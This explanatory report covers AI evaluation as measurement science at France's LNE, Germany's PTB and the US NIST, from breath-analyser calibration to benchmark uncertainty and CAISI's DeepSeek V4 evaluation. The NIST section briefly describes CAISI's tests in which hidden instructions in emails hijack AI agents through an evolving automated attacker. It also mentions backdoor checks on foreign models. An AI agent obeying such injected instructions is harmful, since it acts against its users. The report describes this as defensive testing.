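# AI evaluation as measurement science at the national metrology institutes LNE, PTB and NIST

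## What metrology institutes do and what they ask of a test

Metrology is the science of measurement, including how sure we can be of a measured value. A national metrology institute is the public body that keeps a country's measurement standards and links other people's measurements to those standards. France has the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), Germany the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) and the United States the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institutes belong to an international system that keeps measurements comparable across borders. Duncan's *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI* explains this from the viewpoint of Britain's institute, the National Physical Laboratory.

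All three institutes now also apply measurement science to AI systems. Two of them, LNE and NIST, take part in their governments' AI safety and security work. LNE does so through INESIA, the joint French institute for AI evaluation and security that the government launched in January 2025, and NIST through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Institute, regulator, committee, university

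A metrology institute often works for regulators but does not itself make or enforce rules. One example is the testing of the breath analysers that French police use to measure drivers' alcohol levels. A government order, the Ministère délégué à l'Industrie's *Arrêté relatif au contrôle des éthylomètres* (2003), sets out which checks an analyser must pass and the largest error it may make. The Ministère de l'Économie, de l'Industrie et de l'Emploi's *Décision n° 08.00.110.008.1 du 1er août 2008* (2008) appointed LNE to carry out checks. Under the 2003 order, a laboratory that loses its accreditation (an outside body's finding that it is competent) also loses its appointment.

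Metrology institutes lend experts to standards committees, which write technical documents by agreement and have no laboratories of their own. LNE sends about 80 experts a year to nearly 90 French committees and about 20 European and international ones, according to *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)* (de Mercey and Pillet, 2025), an inspection report for the French economy ministry.

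Metrology institutes differ less sharply from university laboratories, since 120 of LNE's 589 employees work in research and the institute trains doctoral students. But a university group can drop a method after publishing the paper, while an institute has to maintain its reference equipment for as long as anyone depends on it. De Mercey and Pillet put that upkeep at about 35% of the activity of France's metrology laboratories. LNE also has around 5,000 paying customers.

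An AI safety institute has a wider and vaguer task than a metrology institute. INESIA's list of tasks covers systemic risks to national security, support for AI regulation, and the performance and reliability of AI models. Only the work on performance and reliability is recognisably metrology.

The institutes' work builds on measurement, which assigns a value to a quantity. Calibration compares an instrument's readings with known reference values to determine how accurate the readings are. A test compares measured results with a requirement, and in certification a third party states in writing that a product meets the requirement. Metrologists and lawyers use the term "conformity assessment" for checking products against requirements by test, inspection or certification. The calibration of the instruments limits how reliable a test can be, which in turn limits the reliability of any certificate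 based on it.

### The breath analyser: what the instrument should measure

LNE's largest contract, worth about €2 million a year, is with the French interior ministry for checking police breath analysers. A breath analyser is simple enough to illustrate all of the field's vocabulary, most of which comes from the *International vocabulary of metrology* (VIM), produced by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a group of eight international organisations.

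The first term is the measurand, which JCGM's *VIM3 2.3 measurand* defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". For a French breath analyser, it is the mass of alcohol per litre of exhaled air. The legal limit for drivers is 0.25 mg/L, which Prévention routière's *Alcoolémie* (2024) equates with 0.5 grams per litre of blood. The public cares about whether the driver is dangerous, which the instrument does not measure. It does not measure blood alcohol either, and the French order forbids it to display a converted value.

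A driver who has just swallowed a drink has alcohol in the mouth and throat. An analyser may measure the alcohol in that breath accurately and still miss the intended quantity, which is alcohol in air from the lungs. The French order addresses this through procedure, so a good part of the measurement depends on more than the sensor. The analyser carries a warning not to blow within a set time of consuming anything, up to 30 minutes depending on the model. Portable models can take two breaths. If both results are 0.25 mg/L or more and agree closely enough, the display shows the lower one, and if they disagree, the cycle is void.

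### From the reading back to the kilogram

To check an instrument, a laboratory needs a reference value that it already knows well enough to judge the instrument by. For breath analysers, this starts with a solution of ethanol and water. LNE mixes the two in measured amounts, confirms the concentration by chromatography and sells the solution with a certificate. According to LNE's *Certified reference material for hydroalcoholic solutions* (2021), the solution keeps for four months unopened and 30 days once opened.

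Breath analysers need a gas, however, and *Certified reference materials for breath alcohol control* (Lalere, Gantois and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to produce one from the solution, either by bubbling air through it or by metering gas and liquid with flow controllers. At 34 °C, roughly the temperature of breath, a solution of about 0.643 g/L gives air with 0.25 mg/L of alcohol, which is the French limit. LNE's formula for solutions in that range (0.74% of the concentration plus 0.0002 g/L) gives an uncertainty of about 0.005 g/L, or 0.8%, for this solution. LNE's *Regulatory verification of evidential breath analysers (EBA)* describes test benches that also imitate the humidity and carbon dioxide of breath and the volume and duration of different people's exhalations, and can add interfering substances.

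JCGM defines calibration as having two steps. If the bench delivers 0.250 mg/L and the analyser shows 0.256, the laboratory first records that relation, with the uncertainties on both sides, and does the same at several other concentrations. It then uses the relation in reverse, to turn a reading of 0.256 into a result of 0.250. The yearly check of a police analyser is cruder and tests only whether the error stays within a tolerance. The original order, signed in 2003 and since amended by ministers, allowed an error of 0.032 mg/L either way below 0.400 mg/L, 8% from there up to 2.000 mg/L, and 30% above that. The tolerance reflects what the state needs from the instrument, and near the legal limit it allowed an error of almost 13%.

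The reference has to be much more accurate than whatever is tested against it. In a test report on a consumer breath tester, LNE (2024) put the uncertainty of its test gas at no more than 0.007 mg/L, about a fifth of that tolerance.

A single good reading proves little, so laboratories repeat measurements in two ways. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* defines repeatability as the agreement between results when the same operator uses the same instrument and procedure in the same place over a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement between results when places, operators and measuring systems change. An analyser can give repeatable results that are not reproducible, for instance because every reading in one laboratory depends on the same badly set thermometer. Institutes also check their own work this way. Before a European project began in 2016, only two of them, LNE and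 Germany's materials institute BAM, made certified alcohol solutions. The project of Lalere and colleagues helped eight more countries build up production and included a comparison between laboratories to check whether their solutions agreed.

Traceability requires what JCGM's *VIM3 2.41 metrological traceability* calls a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which adds to the uncertainty. For example, a breath-alcohol reading of 0.27 mg/L in a police station depends on the analyser's last check, for which a laboratory supplied gas of known concentration. The gas's concentration was determined from a certified solution, and the solution's from weighed ethanol. The balance used for the weighing was calibrated with mass standards, which are themselves traceable to the kilogram, a unit that the International System of Units defines through constants of nature. If any link in this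 chain is undocumented, the reading is not traceable, even if it is accurate.

JCGM notes that traceability does not guarantee that a result's uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that there are no mistakes. A laboratory also cannot get traceability merely by owning something with an institute's name on it. NIST, for example, holds other organisations responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results to NIST standards.

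### An uncertainty budget

Measurement uncertainty is a stated range within which the true value should lie, at a given level of confidence. Laboratories calculate it from a budget that lists every possible source of error. Each entry is a standard uncertainty, in effect the standard deviation of that error. The figures below are invented and describe a single analyser reading near the legal limit.

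| Source of uncertainty (invented figures) | Standard uncertainty, mg/L | Square, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| Test gas at the last check | 0.002 | 4 |
| Temperature and humidity | 0.004 | 16 |
| Drift since the last check | 0.005 | 25 |
| Scatter between breaths | 0.006 | 36 |
| Combined | 0.009 | 81 |

The four entries add up to 0.017, but it would be odd for all four errors to reach their typical size in the same direction at once. When errors are independent, their squares add, so the combined standard uncertainty is the root of the sum of squares:

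u = √(0.002² + 0.004² + 0.005² + 0.006²) = 0.009 mg/L

Doubling this gives the expanded uncertainty, 0.018 mg/L. If the combined error roughly follows a bell curve, the range within 0.018 mg/L of the measured value has about a 95% chance of containing the true value. LNE's certificates for its alcohol solutions use the same factor of two.

A reading of 0.27 mg/L then means a value between 0.252 and 0.288, all of it above the limit of 0.25. A reading of 0.26 means 0.242 to 0.278, so the driver may be over or under the limit. The law must specify in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt in such cases.

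The budget also shows which improvements would reduce the uncertainty most. A perfect test gas would lower the total only from 0.0090 to 0.0088, while halving the scatter between breaths would lower it to 0.0073. The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If the drift and the temperature error have a common cause, they tend to push the reading in the same direction, and the formula then gives too small a total, which can't be detected from the result alone.

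According to JCGM's *VIM3 2.1 measurement*, measurement "does not apply to nominal properties", which are categories such as blood group. This limit matters for AI because much of what AI systems produce consists of categories too, such as spam or not spam, tumour or no tumour. The draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, has a new chapter on nominal properties. It calls determining them "examination" and defines separate terms for its uncertainty, calibration and traceability. Most of these terms come from clinical laboratories, which have long had the same problem. A count of a classifier's mistakes is already a quantity in the ordinary sense, but most of what people want to know about AI still has no agreed unit or reference value.

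### Why the institutes took up AI

A hospital that wants software to read X-rays has little evidence of how well a product works beyond the seller's own figures. *Artificial intelligence evaluation* (Avrin, 2023), written by the head of AI evaluation at LNE, starts from this problem and argues that supply alone drives the market when there are no shared ways to measure performance. Shared measurements would let buyers compare products and help developers steer their research and prove a lead over competitors. Regulators need them too, because laws such as the European Union's AI Act set requirements that somebody has to check. Duncan argues that metrology institutes should do this work because they are independent and can work with rival companies without having a stake in which one wins.

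LNE sells no AI models, but it does sell tests and certificates and earns nearly 80% of its income itself, so it has a financial interest in companies needing testing. Public money has also influenced its choice of research subjects. De Mercey and Pillet report that LNE prefers research projects for which others pay at least half, and therefore concentrates on fields with state or European programmes, including AI and quantum technology.

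Metrology institutes count two different activities as AI work. The first is using AI to make measurements or to help the people who make them. For example, PTB has launched a language-model assistant called ChAmp for reviewing technical documentation, according to the newsletter International Metrology Digest (2026). The second is measuring AI itself, such as how often a diagnostic system errs or how a robot copes with obstacles. Duncan's article moves from one to the other without a break. The two overlap when a neural network is part of an instrument, because the network's errors must be measured and included in the instrument's uncertainty budget. But an assistant that speeds up paperwork provides no evidence about whether an AI system is safe, so it helps to separate the two kinds of work when counting an institute's AI projects.

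### The size of the three institutes

De Mercey and Pillet include a comparison of what governments spent on their national metrology laboratories in 2024, excluding infrastructure.

| Country | Yearly scientific budget | Staff | Budget per million euros of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | €700 million | 2,600 | €28.80 |
| Germany | €180 million | 1,250 | €41.80 |
| France | €25 million | 285 | €8.50 |

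The inspectors urge caution with the figures because countries organise metrology differently, but say they at least show orders of magnitude. Another reason for caution is that LNE supplied the figures and would like a larger subsidy. The French staff figure of 225 full-time equivalents appears to count the researchers in a national network of ten laboratories that LNE coordinates. LNE alone employs 589 people, most of them outside research. Still, no plausible correction would close the sevenfold budget gap between France and Germany. The budgets cover all of metrology, so they do not show how much an institute spends on AI.

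## AI evaluation at France's LNE and Germany's PTB

LNE tests complete AI systems, from speech software to walking robots, and takes part in France's AI safety work through INESIA. PTB mostly studies the data and methods behind medical AI.

### How LNE tests an AI system

LNE's AI evaluation department has about 15 people. LNE (2025) claims more than 15 years in the field and more than 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics. That is around 100 a year, which would be a lot for such a small team if each one were a full study. But LNE does not say what it counts as one evaluation, so a competition with ten developers and four tasks could count as one or as forty.

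The simplest tests use a database of recordings for which people have already written down the right answers. One example is REPERE, a French competition in recognising people in television programmes, for which LNE ran the evaluations. As Kahn, Galibert and colleagues explained in *A presentation of the REPERE challenge* (2012), a system had to identify who was speaking and who was visible. It could use voices, faces, captions and names that people mentioned. The main score counted wrong names (C), people the system missed (M) and people it reported who were not there (F), and divided the total by the number of appearances in the reference answers (N):

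error rate = (C + M + F) / N

In an invented example with 200 appearances, a system that gives 24 wrong names, misses 40 people and adds 10 who were absent has an error rate of 74/200, or 37%. PERCOL, a team from four French laboratories, came first in the main task of the 2014 round, as its members Bechet, Bendris, Charlet and colleagues reported in *Multimodal understanding for person recognition in video broadcasts* (2014).

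A ranking like this identifies the best entrant on those programmes. Deciding whether the winner was good enough for a given use would require a maximum acceptable error, like the tolerance for breath analysers. The score also gives equal weight to a missed person and a wrong name. That may suit a television archive, but it would be a poor choice for the police, who could question the wrong person as a result of a wrong name.

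Recorded data work less well for robots, because a robot's actions change what it sees next. If it turns left, a video filmed while driving straight is no longer useful. In 2018, LNE therefore conceived LE.IA, short for "AI evaluation laboratory" in French, a set of test platforms. De Mercey and Pillet describe two working platforms and one that LNE still plans to build.

LE.IA Simulation, in use since 2023, runs a robot's software in a virtual world. LNE can vary the surroundings in several million ways and repeat any scenario exactly. The simulation tests only the algorithm, though, and leaves out the time the robot's own computer needs to process data. For example, a robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and takes 0.4 seconds to react travels 0.6 metres before it responds. A simulation without that delay could show a safe stop where the real robot would hit someone.

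LE.IA Immersion, which LNE opened at its Trappes site on 14 May 2024, closes part of this gap by feeding simulated data into a physical robot. A two-legged robot, for instance, physically moves its legs while its software receives data from a virtual environment. LNE can then measure the robot's mobility, decisions and reaction time as it runs on its own computing power and battery. Since the data come from the simulator, the test presumably reveals little about faults in the robot's cameras, such as poor vision in low light.

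The inspectors put the cost of LE.IA Immersion at €1.5 million, although the contributions they list add up to €1.669 million. The largest, €750,000, came from the European Union through its Testing and Experimentation Facilities. LNE takes part in three of these facilities, which offer companies subsidised tests in health, smart cities, and food and farming.

The planned LE.IA Action will put robots through physical courses with rough ground, mazes, door handles and valves. Cameras will track their movements, and a climate chamber will test whether they still work in heat or cold. Some modules may resemble NIST's, which would make the two institutes' results easier to compare. LNE had no firm opening date when the inspectors reported. Physical tests include what the simulator leaves out, but nobody can run millions of them, so LNE will need the simulator to find the situations worth building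 physically.

### INESIA

LE.IA was designed mainly for robots and other devices. LNE's work on general-purpose language models falls more under INESIA, which the government launched on 31 January 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit. INESIA has no legal personality. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* explains that the launch lets existing bodies work to a common strategy without creating a new entity.

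The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) steer INESIA. LNE does the technical work with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science research institute Inria, and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. France belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes through INESIA.

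LNE's known contribution began before the launch, with work in 2024 on a project, intended for INESIA, that compares how well large language models perform in different languages. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 70% in French, the model may be worse at French, but the translator may also have made some questions harder or ambiguous. One way to separate the two effects is to have several people translate the same questions independently and see how much the score changes. If it changes by ten points from one translation to another, the gap between English and French is weak evidence that the model is worse at French.

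De Mercey and Pillet found that in early 2025 LNE was still waiting for a roadmap from the SGDSN and the DGE. INESIA's money was to come from existing programmes under France 2030, the state's investment plan, particularly a "grand challenge" on AI evaluation. None of the €36 million set aside for that challenge had been used.

Delays of this kind were common in French AI policy. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the state's auditors, the Cour des comptes, covers the 2023–2025 phase of the national AI strategy. The state had planned to spend €1.1 billion, a third less than it first announced, and had used only 35% of that by 30 June 2025. The auditors blame the underspending on the slow start of most schemes and call the strategy's governance complex. INESIA does not obviously simplify that governance, since it has two departments in charge and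 four bodies doing the work.

In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). The programme is also part of France 2030, but it is unclear whether its money comes from the unspent €36 million and how much of its budget, if any, will go to LNE. Inria and LNE do have a framework agreement, signed in May 2024, under which they planned to develop ways of assessing the risks of general-purpose models, build tests for uses that the EU's AI Act covers, and hold regular evaluation campaigns.

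On 7 December 2026 France's national institute, apparently INESIA, released a first batch of its work. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents this as France's attempt to gain influence in AI safety while it is far behind the United States and China in building models. *AI and Cybersecurity*, by France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs (CIANum), calls for a European network of public and private model evaluators built around INESIA and Europe's leading AI laboratories.

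### Plenty of research, few customers

The inspectors place LNE's AI work "at the crossroads". Its AI research income grew by €120,000 in 2024, to €1.153 million from 19 study contracts. That is roughly a sixth of the €6.8 million that LNE earned from study contracts in all fields. Inria's new programme is almost twelve times as large as LNE's 2024 AI research income, though Inria will presumably spend the money over several years.

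Commercial work did less well. Some public contracts ended in 2024, and LNE found nothing to replace them. LNE told de Mercey and Pillet that private demand had not materialised and that most requests came from public authorities. Companies have little reason to pay for conformity tests before they know the requirements, and the inspectors partly blamed the AI Act for leaving companies, especially small ones, unsure what they would have to do.

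This matters more at LNE than it would at an institute that relies on state funding. LNE expects its commercial activities at least to cover their costs, and it has stopped some product tests that lost money, such as those on toys. It was still reviewing its AI strategy when the inspectors reported, and planned to look for customers for LE.IA Immersion. It has nevertheless protected AI evaluation so far. When it cut the hours its experts spend on standards committees, it left the committees on toy safety, tobacco and fire resistance but stayed in the one on AI. Its plan to 2030 allows total staff to grow by at most 5%, or about 30 people, and lists AI evaluation among the areas that should get them.

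The weak market is poor evidence of how good LNE's tests are, but it strains LNE's budget and affects which tests it can afford to develop. Without paying customers, the department depends on public programmes, which can favour research on language models one year and farm robots the next.

### PTB: medical data and explanations with a known answer

PTB adopted an AI strategy in 2022 and set up a competence centre for AI, KI-Met, in January 2025. Its work focuses on medicine, where errors can have serious consequences and manufacturers already have to prove to outsiders that their products are safe.

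One result is a framework for judging the data that developers use to train medical AI. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues at PTB published it in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024). They searched three literature databases, found 5,408 studies and kept 120. From these they drew up 15 aspects of a dataset that developers should examine, in five groups:

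| Group | Example of a question to ask about a set of X-rays |
|---|---|
| Measurement process | Did a faulty scanner or a careless doctor introduce errors? |
| Timeliness | Do the images still reflect current equipment and practice? |
| Representativeness | Does the set include enough women, old people and rare diseases? |
| Informativeness | Are many of the images near-copies of each other? |
| Consistency | Did all hospitals record diagnoses by the same rules? |

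METRIC yields no overall score, and one would be hard to justify because the importance of each aspect depends on what the product is for. A dataset with few elderly patients, for example, may be fine for a children's hospital. METRIC is therefore closer to a checklist than to a measurement, although some of its aspects, such as the share of missing values, are easy to quantify.

Another line of work at PTB is closer to calibration. Doctors often want to know why a model has classified an X-ray as diseased. Explanation methods produce a heat map marking the parts of the image that mattered most. Real X-rays usually have no independent record of which parts should have mattered, so nobody can check the map. Stefan Haufe's group at PTB and the Technical University of Berlin therefore creates artificial data in which the right answer is known.

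A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model sees only two spots in an image. The brightness of spot 1 depends on the disease, z, and on the scanner's setting, d. The brightness of spot 2 depends on the scanner alone, and the scanner's setting has nothing to do with who is ill:

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

The best way to recover z is to subtract x₂ from x₁. With a disease signal of 1 and a scanner setting of 3, the model receives 4 and 3 and correctly outputs 1. It gives spot 2 a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight of spot 1. An explanation method that goes by the weights will therefore mark both spots as equally important, even though spot 2 contains no trace of the disease and someone who saw only that spot could do no better than guess. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it cancels out noise in other features.

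Wilming, Budding, Müller and Haufe (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built this trap into small artificial images. They proposed as a minimum condition that a method should rate a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with what the model predicts. They tested common explanation methods, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, and found that most could not distinguish informative features from suppressors. In *XAI-TRIS* (2024), Clark, Wilming and Haufe made the task harder by hiding Tetris-like shapes in noisy images and using nonlinear relations. Popular methods often did no better than random guessing or a simple edge-detection filter.

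The explanation methods arguably did nothing wrong. The model in the example really does use spot 2, and a developer who wants to understand the model should know that. But this does not help a doctor who takes the highlighted area to be diseased tissue. The developer and the doctor want different quantities, just as breath alcohol and fitness to drive are different quantities, and a heat map does not indicate which one it shows. The PTB condition suits the doctor's purpose better than the developer's.

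Artificial images provide a reference value here, as certified gas does for a breath analyser. They are far simpler than X-rays, so a method that passes could still fail in a hospital. A method that fails on them would need further evidence before it could be trusted on harder images.

None of this work is on frontier AI, and PTB is not known to have evaluated any of the most capable general-purpose models. Nor is it known to have a role in a German AI safety body like LNE's role in INESIA. PTB's methods could still help people who study such models, because explanations of a language model's behaviour also need to be checked against cases where the correct explanation is known.

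### Working at LNE or PTB

Because INESIA is not a legal entity, people who want to do its work must be employed by one of its members or by the departments that steer it. At LNE, the AI team's tests require skills in machine learning, language processing, simulation and robotics. Only about 2% of LNE's employees had fixed-term contracts at the end of 2024. LNE made 49 permanent hires that year across all fields, 60% of them in technical and research roles, but its AI team of fifteen can account for only a few of these hires.

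According to de Mercey and Pillet, LNE had between 19 and 24 doctoral projects a year from 2021 to 2024, across all fields. Its agreement with the state for 2025 to 2029 sets a target of 15. The inspectors attribute the lower number to smaller budgets and describe it as a minimum.

Pay is a known weakness at LNE because the state limits how fast the average pay of existing staff may rise, even though LNE earns most of its own income. LNE says its limit is low compared with those of other public bodies and makes it harder to attract and keep people with rare skills. It seemed close to getting an exemption in 2024 but did not have one when the inspectors reported. Individual bonuses average about 5% of yearly pay, and managers and sales staff can earn up to 15% on top for meeting targets. All staff also receive a share of profits, equivalent to 6% of the wage bill in 2024. The inspectors found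 that the bonus system had come to reward seniority more than performance, and LNE began to revise it in 2025. Despite the limits on pay, turnover was lower than in industry, with new permanent hires making up only about 8.5% of the permanent workforce in 2024.

Guillaume Avrin, who headed AI evaluation at LNE, became France's national coordinator for AI in 2023. The post is at the DGE, which now helps steer INESIA.

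PTB is closer to an academic employer. Many of its research posts are fixed-term and tied to a project, and doctoral candidates get their degrees from a university because PTB cannot award them. Its AI researchers work in different laboratories, so it is hard to give a headcount comparable to LNE's fifteen. The work would suit a statistician or medical physicist who wants to publish on methods for testing AI more than someone who wants to test the newest models.

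## AI evaluation at NIST in the United States

Of the three institutes, NIST has by far the most contact with frontier AI. Developers let CAISI, its AI centre, test unreleased models. NIST researchers have also studied how much uncertainty to attach to a model's test score, a problem closer to classical metrology.

### CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory

In a March 2026 presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) divided its AI research between CAISI and its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL). CAISI tests American and foreign frontier models for general abilities, such as software engineering, and abilities that could help someone carry out a cyber, chemical or biological attack. ITL works on measuring AI more broadly. Its GenAI programme evaluates systems that generate text, images, video or code, and its ARIA programme looks at the benefits and harms of AI applications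 in use. ARIA is still small, with five organisations submitting a total of seven applications to the pilot that NIST described in November 2025.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up at NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST called the first of their kind (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the change as a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

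By late October 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is an executive order that directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (covered in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). The centre's mandate is largely the 2025 text with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of its publications carry the older name, CAISI.

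NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the current mandate. CAISI is the industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, checks foreign models for backdoors, and helps companies write voluntary standards. It is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also meant to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help ensure that the United States dominates international standards, two tasks that would be unusual at most metrology institutes.

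### Access to unreleased models

CAISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements with companies. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these cover evaluations before and after a model's release and allow testing in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets evaluators measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide, such as knowledge of nerve agents. Specialists from other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, contribute through a task force that CAISI chairs.

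By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It shares many of its results only with the developer and other parts of the government, so outsiders cannot judge most of this work. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement of the agreements from an official website by 11 May, though this does not cancel the agreements.

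CAISI has given more detail about how it tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hide instructions in a message, and the agent may obey them. To study this, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. Its automated attacker tries many attacks, keeps the ones that work best, varies them and tries again. CAISI can then compare models by how much searching it takes to find an attack that works. NIST says that ordinary security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are against an attacker who adapts.

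### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

CAISI publishes its findings on Chinese models in more detail. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). CAISI's method deserves scrutiny because its mandate includes promoting American technology.

CAISI used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, from five fields, and chose them before it had the results. Two use unpublished tasks, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on them: PortBench, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, and part of the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The table gives six of the nine results from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

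| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 comes close to the American models on the first three but falls far behind on the last three. DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 level with models about two months old, but CAISI concluded that it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

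To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of solving the task. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800, with a 95% margin of error of ±28 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about twelve, so GPT-5.5 should solve more than 90% of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance. The small American model GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46. If the errors are independent, the margin on its difference from V4 is about 54 points, which is more than the 51 points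 between them, so the two models are too close to rank.

A single scale works best if models that are better at one kind of task are also better at the others. V4 is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking, so its overall score depends on how much each field counts. CAISI weighted all five fields equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each among the nine. V4 did badly on both, so it would probably have scored higher if each benchmark had counted equally. CAISI gives no margin of error for the eight-month lag, although it does for the ability scores the lag is based on.

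The result also depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. CAISI used the same agent software and computing limits for all models. This treats the models equally, but it may suit some better than others, and CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. To run V4 properly, CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, much as a laboratory checks an instrument on a known sample.

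Some of CAISI's findings favoured DeepSeek. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### Two meanings of a test score

If a model answers 85% of the questions in a benchmark correctly, that figure may describe its accuracy on exactly those questions, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. It may also be an estimate of the model's accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark samples, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. In metrological terms, these are two measurands. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them and shows how to calculate the uncertainty of each. CAISI and ITL published the report jointly in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

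An invented example shows why the uncertainties differ. A model gets five tries at each of a benchmark's 200 questions. It always answers 140 of them correctly, and it has a 50% chance of answering each of the other 60 correctly on any try. Its expected score is (140 + 30) / 200, or 85%.

If only these 200 questions matter, the one source of error is luck on the 60 uncertain ones. Let p be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. The variance of a single try is p(1 − p), which is 0 for the 140 easy questions and 0.25 for the 60 uncertain ones. The average over all questions, E[p(1 − p)], is 0.075. With n = 200 questions and k = 5 tries, the 95% margin is

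1.96 × √(E[p(1 − p)] / nk) = 1.96 × √(0.075 / 1000) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

The factor 1.96 is the exact version of the doubling in the breath analyser's budget.

For generalized accuracy there is a second source of error, because another set of 200 questions might have contained 50 or 70 uncertain ones. The size of this error depends on how much p varies between questions. Its variance, Var(p), is 0.0525 here, and the margin becomes

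1.96 × √(Var(p) / n + E[p(1 − p)] / nk) = 1.96 × √(0.0525 / 200 + 0.075 / 1000) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

So the same test gives 85 ± 1.7% or 85 ± 3.6%, depending on what the evaluator wants to know. The formulas also show where extra effort pays off:

| Test design (invented example) | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 try each | ±3.8 | ±4.9 |
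| 200 questions, 5 tries each | ±1.7 | ±3.6 |
| 200 questions, unlimited tries | 0 | ±3.2 |
| 800 questions, 5 tries each | ±0.8 | ±1.8 |

Repeating the same questions soon stops helping with generalized accuracy. Only new questions can bring the margin much below three points.

### What a three-point lead is worth

Suppose a second model scores 82%. It also always gets the 140 easy questions right, but it answers the other 60 correctly only 40% of the time. On these 200 questions, the margin for the difference is ±2.4 points, so the first model's three-point lead is probably real. For generalized accuracy, an evaluator who treats the two scores as independent gets a margin of ±5.5 points and cannot tell which model is better.

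But the scores are not independent, because both models answered the same questions. A set with too many hard questions would lower both scores and leave the difference about the same. The evaluator should therefore subtract one model's result from the other's on each question and calculate the margin from those 200 differences. The margin is then ±2.5 points, so the three-point lead exceeds it even for generalized accuracy.

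Pairing helps this much only because the same questions are hard for both models. If the rival's 60 uncertain questions were all easy for the first model, the margin for the paired difference would be ±6.4 points, larger than the margin for independent scores. Readers cannot tell which case applies from a leaderboard that lists only 85% and 82%.

The real data show the same pattern. Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. A common shortcut is to calculate the margin of error from the spread of question scores alone. This makes the margin too wide for benchmark accuracy. The shortcut is valid for generalized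 accuracy, although more tries per question would narrow the margin.

### What the statistical models add

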